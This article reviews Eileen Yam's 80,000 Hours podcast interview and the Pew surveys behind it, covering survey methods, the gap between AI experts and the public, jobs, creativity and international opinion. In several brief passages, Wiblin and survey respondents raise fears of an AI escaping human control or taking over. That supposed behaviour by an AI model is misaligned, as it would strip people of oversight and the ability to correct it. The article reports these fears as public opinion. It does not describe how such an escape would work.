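# Eileen Yam on the 80,000 Hours podcast: how the US public sees AI

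## The interview and the surveys behind it

Eileen Yam directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, a polling and social research organization in Washington, DC. Rob Wiblin interviewed her for the 80,000 Hours Podcast on September 25, 2025, about what Americans think of artificial intelligence (AI), and the episode came out on November 20. They discussed three Pew reports from that year, which show that the US public is far more worried about AI than the people who work on it. The reliability of that finding depends on how Pew collected its answers and on whether people who rarely think about AI have opinions about it that a survey can measure.

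Yam came to the subject from public health. Her Pew Research Center biography lists a doctorate from the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and two decades of social science and health research in more than 20 countries, for employers such as the Population Council and Mathematica.

Pew grew out of a research project that started in 1990, and since 2004 it has been a subsidiary of a charity, The Pew Charitable Trusts. Most of its money comes from that parent, which is what Yam meant when telling Wiblin that the work was "largely self-funded". According to Pew Research Center's *Our Funding*, the Center takes no money from governments or political parties, does no contract work and lets no funder choose its topics. The Pew Charitable Trusts list advocacy among their own activities, but they keep the polling in a separate body that takes no policy positions. So no AI company or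 campaign group is paying for a particular answer, which removes one common reason to distrust a poll, though it doesn't show whether the right people answered or whether they understood the questions.

Wiblin cared about the neutrality because, he said, newer organizations that polled on AI often had "some sort of agenda". 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, and its podcast, which it now bills as a show about AI, has many listeners who work in the field or want to. According to the transcript, Wiblin counted himself and almost everyone he discusses AI with as insiders, "just completely out of touch" with how the public feels. He thought this gap came from insiders thinking about AI all day, rather than from ignorance on either side. He worried that when the two groups meet in politics, the argument could go in directions that the heads of AI companies do not expect.

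### The three reports

Yam had a different role in each report. Yam was one of several colleagues who gave input on *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025), which came out in February. Yam was on the research team for April's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), but was not an author. Yam co-wrote *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), which Pew released in September, eight days before the recording.

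| Report | Who answered | When | Share of those sampled who answered | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Parker | 5,273 employed adults | October 7–13, 2024 | 90% | ±1.7 points |
| McClain and colleagues, public | 5,410 adults | August 12–18, 2024 | 91% | ±1.6 points |
| McClain and colleagues, experts | 1,013 AI experts | August 14–October 31, 2024 | 12% | ±3.1 points |
| Kennedy and colleagues | 5,023 adults | June 9–15, 2025 | 88% | ±1.6 points |

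Wiblin described the three surveys of about 5,000 people as surveys of the general public, and Yam did not correct him, but the October survey covered only people with jobs. The experts' answers were also more than a year old when the episode appeared.

### How Pew surveys the public

All of Pew's respondents from the public belong to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults who have agreed to take its surveys regularly. People can't sign themselves up. About once a year, Pew draws a random sample of home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers between 90% and 98% of the population, and mails each household a letter with a reward in advance. Pew asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that the place doesn't simply go to whoever in the household is most eager to take surveys. This makes the panel a probability-based sample, meaning that people are selected at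 random and nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Before 2018, Pew recruited by dialing random telephone numbers.

For the June 2025 survey, Pew sampled 5,737 members of the panel, and 5,023 responded, 4,842 online and 181 by telephone with a live interviewer. They answered in English or Spanish, and Pew paid them $5 to $20 each. Pew included every non-Hispanic Asian panelist so that it would have enough to report on separately, then weighted their answers to match the group's share of the population. Researchers removed three people whose answers looked careless.

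Pew then weights the answers, counting some more and others less so that the sample resembles the country. In the simplest case, if a group makes up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each of its members counts double. Each panelist starts with a weight based on their odds of ending up on the panel. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches census figures for age, sex, education, race and region, and figures from other sources for religion, party, volunteering and how often people use the internet. In June 2025 Pew also matched the sample to the turnout and result of the 2024 presidential election. Pew caps the most extreme weights so that a few unusual respondents can't swing a result.

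Pew keeps its questions deliberately plain. Yam said that before asking about AI, Pew defines it in one sentence as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures. This definition does not distinguish chatbots from the software that flags a suspicious card payment. Yam's test reader is a retired aunt who hasn't used a computer at work for at least a decade. She would struggle with "AI recognizes patterns in data" because both "patterns" and "data" need explaining, so the questions can't use a term like "algorithmic bias". Pew also offers "not sure" as an answer to many questions.

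A drawback of this approach is that two people who give the same answer may have different kinds of AI in mind, and the percentages can't show the difference. Yam acknowledged this, but said that a seven-line definition would tire people before the first question and that Pew often wants to know how respondents themselves interpret a phrase.

### Why 88% and 3% are both true

Kennedy and colleagues give two response rates for June 2025. One is 88%, the share of the sampled panelists who answered (5,023 out of 5,737). The other is 3%, which also counts the people lost at each step since the recruitment letters were mailed. Suppose Pew approaches 1,000 people. At the published rates, 110 (11%) respond to the recruitment survey, and about 80 of those (73%) agree to join the panel. By June 2025, about 27 of those who joined (34%) are still active, and about 24 of them (88%) take the survey. That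 is 2.4% of the original 1,000, which is consistent with the published 3% given rounding at each step.

The 88%, then, describes people who had already shown that they like taking surveys, or at least don't mind.

The margin of error measures how much a result would vary by chance if Pew repeated the same sampling many times. It doesn't account for either kind of refusal. For a simple random sample of 5,023 people and an answer near 50%, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,023), or 1.4 percentage points. Pew's figure is 1.6 because weighting respondents unequally makes the estimate less precise. Smaller groups have larger margins, such as 4.2 points for the 761 adults under 30.

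The error from refusals depends on how much the people who respond differ from those who don't. If r is the share who respond, the error is (1 − r) multiplied by the gap between the two groups. With no gap there is no error, even at a 3% response rate. But if, to use invented numbers, 50% of responders are worried about AI and 45% of otherwise similar people who ignored the letter are, the survey would be off by 0.97 × 5, or almost 5 points, three times the stated margin.

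Weighting shrinks that gap where it comes from traits Pew can measure. If graduates join panels more readily and also feel differently about AI, matching on education corrects for that. Two of the benchmarks look well chosen for this topic: internet use, because 96% of the respondents answered online, and volunteering, which is a rough stand-in for the public-spiritedness that makes people fill in surveys. Weighting can't correct for a difference between two people of the same age, education, party and internet habits, one of whom joined the panel while the other ignored the invitation. Pew can't match on feelings about technology because no census records them. Someone who distrusts data collection might well refuse a pollster and dislike AI for the same reason, in which case Pew would understate the worry. Pew could also overstate it, if people with no interest in public questions are both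 hard to recruit and untroubled by AI.

Wiblin asked whether weighting can make up for the kinds of people who don't respond. Yam answered that Pew samples addresses at random and has no stake in the result. Both points are true, but they don't fully answer the question, because random selection determines whom Pew invites, not who accepts. Still, nonresponse could erase the main findings only if the missing 97% were very different from respondents with the same demographics, which seems unlikely. It could more easily account for differences of 2 or 3 points.

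### Who the experts are

There is no list of AI experts to draw a random sample from, so Pew built one. Researchers collected the names of authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a big academic meeting on machine learning, to trade shows and gatherings on ethics and government. After removing people who lived outside the US, the researchers had 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

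Yam told Wiblin that Pew "invited 1,000" experts. The methodology chapter by McClain and colleagues shows that Pew emailed nearly eight times that many, and that 1,013 completed the survey, a response rate of 12%. The first 600 invitations, sent in August 2024, drew very few replies. Pew waited until the academic year had begun, rewrote the invitation, and tested a $25 gift card on half of a batch of 400 people. It then included the gift card in the final design and sent three rounds of reminders.

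Pew does not weight the experts' answers because nobody has counted the country's AI experts, so there is no way to tell whether a given group is too large in the sample. The results therefore represent only the experts who responded, as Pew states repeatedly. The margin of error in the table, ±3.1 points, accounts for chance but not for any differences between these experts and the seven in eight who did not take part.

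The expert sample was visibly skewed in some ways. Nearly eight in ten were under 45, and 40% were students. One of Yam's colleagues had told Wiblin that the group leaned young or junior. Wiblin guessed that chief executives have no time for surveys, and Yam added that many graduate students attend these conferences as authors and presenters. Men made up 74% of the sample, which matters because they were much more optimistic than the women. Colleges and universities employed 66% of the sample, and private companies 21%. Most of the experts were therefore academics, many of them early in their careers, though the podcast and Wiblin's post about the episode tend to describe them as the people "building these systems". The survey is only weak evidence of what staff at the leading AI companies think.

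### Is it too early to ask?

Wiblin opened the interview with a critic's objection that polls about AI may record opinions nobody really holds, because most people haven't thought much about AI and many have hardly used it.

Survey researchers have long worried that people give opinions they don't hold. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse looked at Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On some questions, many of them switched sides in a pattern close to chance, as if they had no view and were answering to be polite. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they asked gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

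Yam first replied that 95% of US adults have heard at least a little about AI, so asking them about it is not like asking about an imaginary law. But only 47% had heard a lot. The other 48% had heard a little, which people can do without knowing much about the subject. Yam said later in the interview that when Pew described six everyday uses of AI in 2022, only about three in ten people recognized all six.

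The "not sure" option guards better against made-up answers. Yam said that up to the low 20s percent of respondents choose it, and on some questions the share is higher. In August 2024, a third of adults were not sure whether AI was more likely to help or harm them personally, and Yam likened them to undecided voters. Since so many people choose "not sure" when they can, respondents are probably not making up views to please Pew. Lin and Parker used a stricter safeguard, close to the one Bishop tried. They did not ask the 17% of workers who had never heard of AI in the workplace how they felt about it, but kept them in the total. The 52% of workers who said they were worried are therefore about 63% of those who were asked.

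Pew's best-known question doesn't offer a "not sure" option. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and in June 2025, 98% of adults picked one of the three. Some of the 38% who chose "equally" may have had no view. But people answering at random would choose each option about equally often, so guesswork is unlikely to explain why 50% were more concerned and 10% more excited.

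Yam's remaining argument was that early polls give later ones something to compare with, as with internet use, which rose from about 40% of adults in the 1990s to well over 90%. Internet use is a behavior, though, and people can report it without having an opinion. For attitudes, the better evidence is that the concerned share barely moved over three yearly polls, at 52%, 51% and 50%. A total can stay steady even if many people change their minds in opposite directions, and checking for this requires interviewing the same people again, as Converse did. Pew has a standing panel that could allow it. Wiblin said near the end that this was what he would most like to see, and Yam agreed that it was worth watching but promised nothing. Until someone does it, the general lean toward worry looks reliable enough to use, but answers about uses of AI that most respondents had probably never pictured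 before, such as picking a jury, call for more caution.

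## How experts and the public differed in 2024

In the second half of 2024, Pew asked US adults and its sample of AI experts, most of them academics, many of the same questions. According to McClain and colleagues, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In the table, the expert-public gap is the experts' percentage minus the public's.

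| Answer | AI experts | US adults | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive effect over 20 years on:** | | | |
| The United States | 56% | 17% | +39 |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | +50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | +48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | +40 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | +37 |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% | +8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | +2 |
| **AI is more likely to benefit than harm me** | 76% | 24% | +52 |
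| **Extremely or very concerned about:** | | | |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% | −31 |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% | −20 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | +4 |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The margin of error for each gap combines the margins of the two samples, √(1.6² + 3.1²), or about 3.5 points. The gap on elections is within that margin, and the gap on inaccurate information barely exceeds it. Most of the others are far too large to be due to sampling chance.

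Many of the people who didn't expect AI to have a positive effect were unsure or expected a mix of good and bad. For the country, 35% of the public expected a negative effect, 33% expected good and bad in equal measure, and 16% weren't sure. For themselves personally, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure.

The interview made the gap between experts and the public on productivity sound wider than it was. Yam said that 74% of experts and 17% of the public think AI will make people more productive, but those figures count only people who called it extremely or very likely. They exclude anyone who answered "somewhat likely", so part of the 57-point gap may be a difference in confidence.

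Wiblin also overstated the experts' optimism. He cited the finding that 6% of the public thought it highly likely that AI would make humans happier, and said that experts generally expected AI to improve the human experience. But on that same question, only 22% of the experts thought greater happiness was likely, and 35% thought it unlikely.

### Where they agreed

Both groups worried about AI's effect on information. Besides the concern about inaccurate information shown in the table, roughly two-thirds of the experts and most of the public were highly concerned about people using AI to impersonate others. Similar shares of experts (57%) and adults (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

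Experts were, if anything, more pessimistic than the public about AI's effect on US elections. Among experts, 61% expected harm, compared with 50% of the public, though another 23% of the public weren't sure. For news, 56% of experts and 51% of the public expected harm.

The gap in optimism between experts and the public ranges from 50 points on how people do their jobs to almost nothing on elections. If experts were simply optimistic about their own field, they would presumably be optimistic about elections too, so a good explanation has to account for why they are hopeful about some things and not others.

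### Jobs

In 2024, 64% of the public expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs in 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. A third of the experts expected little difference, and 19% expected more jobs, compared with 5% of the public. The share of the public expecting fewer jobs had risen from 64% to 71% by June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

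The two groups still named many of the same occupations. In each group, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. More of the public than the experts expected fewer jobs for teachers (43% against 31%), while more of the experts expected fewer for lawyers (38% against 23%). The experts may expect new jobs to replace more of the lost ones, but not all of them do. In one of Pew's 30 follow-up interviews with experts, the interviewee guessed that AI creates perhaps 10 jobs for every 1,000 it takes away.

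The experts were much more pessimistic than the public about jobs for truck drivers, with 62% of them expecting fewer, compared with 33% of adults. One possible reason is that 51% of the experts thought the AI of 2024 would do better than professional drivers at driving people around, while only 19% of the public agreed. Someone who thinks AI drives well has a reason to expect both a more productive economy and fewer truck drivers. So some of the expert-public gap may come from different beliefs about what AI can do rather than different feelings about it. Those beliefs can't explain the whole gap, because the public was more likely than the experts to expect AI that thinks on its own. About 40% of adults expected it within 20 years, while 48% of the experts called it unlikely.

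Workers were uneasy too. In Lin and Parker's survey, 52% were worried, and Wiblin mentioned that 32% thought AI would mean fewer opportunities for them in the long run. That share was 42% among workers who used AI in their jobs and 30% among those who didn't. Wiblin guessed that the users are often office workers who can see that they have become easier to replace. Yam contrasted this with the Industrial Revolution, when manual jobs seemed most at risk. The comparison between users and non-users is rough, though, because the non-users include nearly everyone who had never heard of AI in the workplace, and those people have little reason to expect it to reduce their opportunities.

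### Why the experts were more hopeful

Yam suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that experts encounter AI more than the public does, or at least believe that people in general encounter it often. In the 2024 surveys, 79% of the experts thought that people in the US interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of the public said that they themselves did. Some of this difference probably comes from AI that people don't notice, such as spam filters.

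Chatbots allow a cleaner comparison because people know when they are using one. Nearly all the experts (98%) had tried one, compared with a third of the public. Among those who had, 61% of the experts but only 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful, so trying them hadn't brought ordinary users round to the experts' view. Experts may use chatbots more, and for more suitable tasks, so heavier use could still matter. The workers' survey is some evidence against this, since workers who used AI on the job more often expected it to reduce their opportunities.

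Wiblin put more weight on personal stake. People in the industry expect to profit from AI, some through very high salaries, so it makes sense that 76% of the experts expect it to benefit them personally. If money also explained their optimism about the country, experts at private companies should be much more optimistic than those at universities. They were only slightly more optimistic, with 63% expecting a positive effect on the US compared with 55%. The sample included roughly 210 company employees, so the 8-point difference is only just larger than chance would produce. Employer made a bigger difference to trust in companies, which was lacking among 60% of the academics and 39% of the company staff.

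This is a weak test, because academics also benefit from an AI boom. It brings them grants and students, and many of the graduate students in the sample may have been hoping for those salaries. Still, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them and 56% expected its effect on the country to be positive, so at least a fifth distinguished their own interests from everyone else's.

Self-selection is harder to rule out. Wiblin remarked that people who thought AI would do harm might not go into the field, and Yam added that they might not stay. That seems right for many engineers, but Pew also drew names from conferences on ethics, fairness and accountability, which some people attend because they are worried. A single survey can't separate people who were hopeful before they took up AI from those who became hopeful through the work. To tell them apart, Pew would have to survey students before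 they entered the field and again some years later.

Wiblin had another explanation for the answers about "major harm", which 35% of the public and 20% of the experts thought likely. He suspected that experts hear the phrase and think of catastrophe, such as an AI that escapes human control, while the public thinks of lost jobs and weaker relationships. Yam thought he might be right, because people had raised such fears when Pew let them describe AI's risks in their own words. Those answers came from a separate 2025 survey that included no experts, so the idea is plausible but untested. The gap can also be explained without it. When Pew asked about job loss and human connection by name, which left much less room for different readings, the public was still more worried than the experts, by 31 and 20 points, compared with 15 points for "major harm".

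### Men, women and expertise

The differences between men and women are the best evidence that knowing about AI doesn't by itself make people optimistic. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 27 points. Among the public, the figures were 22% and 12%, a gap of 10 points. Female experts were also more likely than male experts to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (24% against 11%).

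Men made up 74% of the expert sample, and they were more positive about AI than the female experts. If the sample had been half women, and men and women had each answered as they did, about 50% of the experts would have been positive instead of 56%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. Even the female experts were more hopeful than the men in the general public.

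Yam linked women's wariness of AI to who builds it. Three-quarters of the experts thought that AI's designers take men's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, while 44% thought so about women's. Among female experts, only 27% thought women's were taken into account that well. Wiblin wondered whether men simply like technologies that resemble science fiction, and mentioned nuclear power, on which he recalled an even larger difference between the sexes. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

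Education doesn't explain much of the gap between experts and the public either, although 86% of the experts had a postgraduate degree. Yam said that 43% of adults with postgraduate degrees were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's latest poll. That is a little below the 54% among people who stopped at high school, but nearly three times the 15% Pew found among experts in 2024.

### Are insiders out of touch?

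Pew asked the experts for their own views but didn't ask them to guess the public's, so its survey doesn't show whether they misjudge public opinion. Many of them may know that most people disagree with them. Wiblin did have a point that insiders can misjudge ordinary life. When Yam told him that 34% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT, he asked whether that could be right.

The survey also can't show whether the experts or the public are right. Most of its forecasts run to about 2044, and whether an effect is "positive" depends partly on values. An AI researcher and a cashier could agree on exactly what will happen to shops and still disagree about whether it is good. The experts are presumably better at judging how soon trucks will drive themselves, but it is less obvious that a doctorate in machine learning helps anyone predict whether people will feel lonelier.

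Pew's published definition of an AI expert requires a paper or a talk at one of the 21 conferences. Yam told Wiblin that he would count as an expert under Pew's definition, but hosting a podcast about AI does not meet that requirement. Pew gave no separate figures for the leaders of AI companies or for AI safety researchers. These two groups could easily differ from the average expert in opposite directions, since company leaders have bet heavily on AI going well and many safety researchers chose their work because they fear it won't. The share of experts who thought major harm likely, 20%, is therefore a poor guide to the views of either group.

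### The public in other countries

Wiblin guessed that insiders were probably just as far from public opinion in the rest of the world. The best test is a 37-country survey that Pew published in September 2026. Its main result is the title of Lippert (2026), *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

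The guess about jobs was about right. The share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs was highest in Australia and South Korea (76%), followed by the United States (71%), with Canada and Britain at 61%, according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of the survey by the Russian news agency АПН. Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected AI to add jobs (27%) than to remove them (26%). In all 37 countries, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, noted that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones.

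About half of adults in Australia, the US, Brazil and Canada were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh, more adults were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Older people were still more concerned than younger people, but most of the recent growth in concern was among the young, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

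South Koreans were among the most likely to expect job losses from AI and the most likely to expect more inequality. Yet only 16% of them were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share among the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's October 2025 report. People can evidently expect AI to destroy jobs without being mainly worried about it, which is a reason not to treat job forecasts as a measure of hostility.

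Other pollsters found similar divisions. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll in which Nigerians were the most positive, on balance, about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazil is also near the top of Pew's list for concern, so a country's ranking depends a good deal on the question asked. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a division within the West. In every country YouGov polled, however, at least two-thirds of workers said they weren't worried about their current job.

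A Gallup poll from the same month as Pew's report found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives. This is compatible with Pew's results, because Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement about the growing use of AI, while Gallup asked whether their feelings were positive or negative. Someone who likes chatbots but worries about where they are heading could report positive feelings to Gallup and more concern than excitement to Pew. Gallup also found a lot of worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Wiblin's guess therefore works fairly well for rich English-speaking countries, and for jobs almost everywhere,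 but the overall mood in the US differs from the mood worldwide.

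## What Americans feared and welcomed in 2025

In June 2025, 57% of US adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, while 25% rated its benefits that way. Kennedy and colleagues also asked whether the growing use of AI would make people better or worse at four things.

| Effect of AI on people's ability to... | Worse | Better | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
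| Form meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Make difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Solve problems | 38% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

Opinion was most lopsided on relationships. Among people who took a side, 91% expected AI to make relationships worse, compared with 77% for creative thinking and 57% for problem solving. But 45% of adults didn't take a side on relationships, and Yam thought many of them could still come to either view.

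Young adults were more pessimistic than older ones about AI's effect on creative thinking and relationships. Among adults under 30, 61% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and older. For relationships, the figures were 58% and 40%. Older people were more often unsure, which accounts for some of the difference.

Wiblin suggested that exposure to AI might be creating the anxiety, since the young use it most. But in the same survey, 42% of people who said they interacted with AI several times a day or more were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 62% of those who did so less than several times a week. This doesn't show that using AI is reassuring, since wary people may avoid it. Older adults were also more likely than the young to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life (56% against 47%), so the young stand out for their worry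 about human abilities rather than for worry in general.

### Evidence on creativity and relationships

These answers show how people expect AI to affect society, but they don't measure actual harm. For example, someone could expect AI to make people less creative without having seen this happen to anyone.

Experiments suggest that AI helps people a little on creative tasks but makes their work more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people working with AI did better on creative tasks than people working without it by 0.27 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 61% of those without. But their ideas were much less varied, by 0.86 standard deviations. In a randomized trial of essay writing, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) likewise found that essays written with heavy use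 of AI were similar to one another. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice.

Both of those results concern work that people did with AI's help, but teachers and parents who worry about lost skills want to know what people can do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested that in randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Those who had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic or reading problems did worse once it was taken away, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. The experiments didn't cover creativity, and the researchers urge caution about extending the result to other tasks. Some of the drop may also come from annoyance at losing the tool, which would wear off.

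There is less sign of harm for relationships. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a month of conversations with relationship-seeking AI had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects. People enjoyed the conversations more at first, but that faded. But a month is a short time, and Wiblin worried about children who spend their whole childhood with chatbots that give them whatever they want.

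### Risks in people's own words

Pew also asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. Researchers sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several.

These percentages describe people who rated the risks as high or very high, not all adults. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), which lists the results question by question, shows that only half the sample was eligible for this question. Within that half, it went to the 1,515 people who had given one of those two ratings. The percentages are shares of all 1,515, including the 16% who wrote nothing. Multiplying them by the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high gives an estimate for all adults, so 27% of this group is about 15% of adults (0.27 × 0.57).

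| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share of those asked | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Inaccurate information | 18% | 10% |
| Loss of control over AI | 17% | 10% |
| People using AI for bad purposes | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |

People who rated the risks as medium, or weren't sure, didn't get this question. Some of them presumably have the same worries, so the last column is closer to a minimum than a full count. With 1,515 people, each percentage in the middle column has a margin of error of roughly 2 or 3 points. Loss of control, which Wiblin called the third-largest worry, was effectively tied with inaccurate information.

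Wiblin was most surprised by the category about erosion of abilities and connections. The answers were mostly about abilities. Of the people asked, 22% wrote that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Only 2% mentioned losing social connection, and 1% mentioned creativity.

A schoolteacher in her forties wrote that children need to develop their own curiosity and critical thinking, and worried that they would leave the hard parts to AI and never feel "the struggle of what real learning is". Both Yam and Wiblin singled out her answer, and Wiblin said it helped him understand the concern. He uses AI for hours a day and has never felt more mentally active, because it handles the routine parts of his work and leaves him the harder ones. But he learned to do the work before he had AI to help, and a six-year-old who can always get a better answer from a chatbot might never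 learn to do it.

The answers about information were mostly about deception. Of the people asked, 11% wrote about not being able to tell what is real, and 6% about AI spreading misinformation. Only 3% brought up AI's own mistakes, though Wiblin said that experts who discuss inaccurate information often ask whether the models give the right answers.

Only 9% named job loss in answer to the open-ended question, though 56% of the public had called it a high concern in 2024. The two surveys were 10 months apart, but their questions differed so much that the figures would be far apart even if nobody had changed their mind. The 2024 survey named job loss and asked how concerned people were about it, so they could be highly concerned about it and every other item on the list. The open-ended question asked for the main reason, so people had to think of job loss unprompted and choose it over everything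 else that came to mind.

The same thing happened within the 2025 survey, where half of all adults expected AI to make relationships worse when Pew asked them directly, but almost nobody volunteered this as the main risk. Closed questions are better for finding out how many people share a worry, and open-ended ones for finding out what is already on their minds. The 9% therefore doesn't show that Americans care little about jobs.

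### What people mean by control

Yam described control as an enduring concern throughout the findings. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she and Wiblin used "control" to refer to several worries that need different remedies.

Some Americans feared that machines would escape human control. Pew asked people who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why, and 9% wrote about AI taking over. One said AI had "already surpassed human intellect", which a colleague of Yam's tagged as a Terminator scenario. Yam said a notable share of respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and thought such films had primed people to fear AI in a way they were never primed to fear smartphones. Pew's published categories don't include a count of these mentions, so it isn't clear how common they were.

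Another 8% wrote that there was no control over AI. Some of these answers were about politics rather than AI disobeying people. For example, a man in his sixties predicted that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI", leaving no time to prepare for the upheaval.

Yam quoted him to illustrate the finding that 61% of adults want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. That figure comes from a separate question about personal control, and stricter laws would satisfy only some of the people who want more of it. The share was up from 55% in 2024. The increase seems to come mostly from people making up their minds, as the share who weren't sure fell from 26% to 21%. People didn't report having less control than a year earlier. In 2025, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 59% in 2024.

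Pew didn't ask what sort of control people wanted, but a survey about medicine gives one example. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, found that 72% of adults think it is extremely or very important for healthcare providers to tell them about using AI in their care. Healthcare Dive reported that in the same survey, 53% said they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI, and nearly half weren't sure whether one already had.

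Yam also connected control with being able to tell AI's work from a person's. In June 2025, 76% of adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text. But 53% had little or no confidence that they could, with 35% "not too confident" and 18% "not at all confident". Yam misstated this result to Wiblin, saying that about half were "not at all confident". Labels on AI-made content might help people tell the difference, but they wouldn't help with a machine that had escaped control.

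### Saved time and help with daily tasks

People who rated AI's benefits as high most often cited efficiency. When Pew asked 687 of them why, 41%, or about 10% of all adults, wrote about getting things done faster or better, or having more time for other things. Another 23% mentioned expanding human or technological abilities, including 13% who named medicine or scientific research. A woman in her sixties hoped for quicker diagnoses in rural areas, where patients depend on one doctor's knowledge.

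The main hope and the main fear are both about AI sparing people effort. Whether that is good depends on whether they would have learned from the effort, so the same person could welcome AI for filling in forms and object to it for homework.

Most people (73%) were willing to let AI assist with their day-to-day tasks, though 60% would do so only "a little" and 13% "a lot". Yam summed up this mix of wariness and willingness with a saying of her former school bus driver, "Get on the bus or be under it." But only 21% of adults were highly concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI, compared with 51% who were highly concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own.

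Thirty-six percent of Americans said that AI had been made a smaller deal than it really is, while only 21% said it had been made a bigger deal. Wiblin had expected the opposite, given how often people accuse the industry of hype.

### Where people would accept AI

Pew asked how big a role AI should play in 10 areas, putting five of them to each half of the sample.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role at all | Not sure |
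|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% | 14% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% | 16% |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32% | 38% | 15% | 14% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% | 16% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% | 18% |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% | 19% |
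| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% | 13% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% | 15% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% | 16% |

Yam said that Pew chose areas that varied in how personal they were and how much a mistake would matter. Americans seem to give more weight to how personal an area is. A false accusation does far more damage than a bad date, yet 61% of Americans would give AI a role in identifying suspects and only 19% in matchmaking. This surprised Wiblin, who worries about mass surveillance. Yam replied that the question makes insiders think of biased facial recognition, while other people may picture something like a digital trail.

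The matchmaking answers may have a similar problem. Wiblin asked whether many people would object to a dating app that used an algorithm to estimate compatibility. Yam pointed out that the question never mentioned apps, and that someone who would never use one might imagine a robot judging a couple. So the 66% probably overstates the opposition to such an app.

People with more education were much more likely to support using AI for technical tasks. Among those with postgraduate degrees, 85% wanted AI to have a role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those who stopped at high school. For weather forecasting, the figures were 88% and 62%. But majorities at every level of education rejected AI in matchmaking, so knowing more about algorithms may not change people's minds about that use.

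People were more evenly divided over using AI for mental health support, which about 45% would allow. Wiblin thought ruling it out was a big mistake, while someone in public health had recently told Yam they were taken aback that so many people would allow it.

### A song and a speech

Yam's favorite questions asked people to imagine liking something and then finding out that AI had been involved. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* covers seven such scenarios, and in each, more people reacted negatively than positively.

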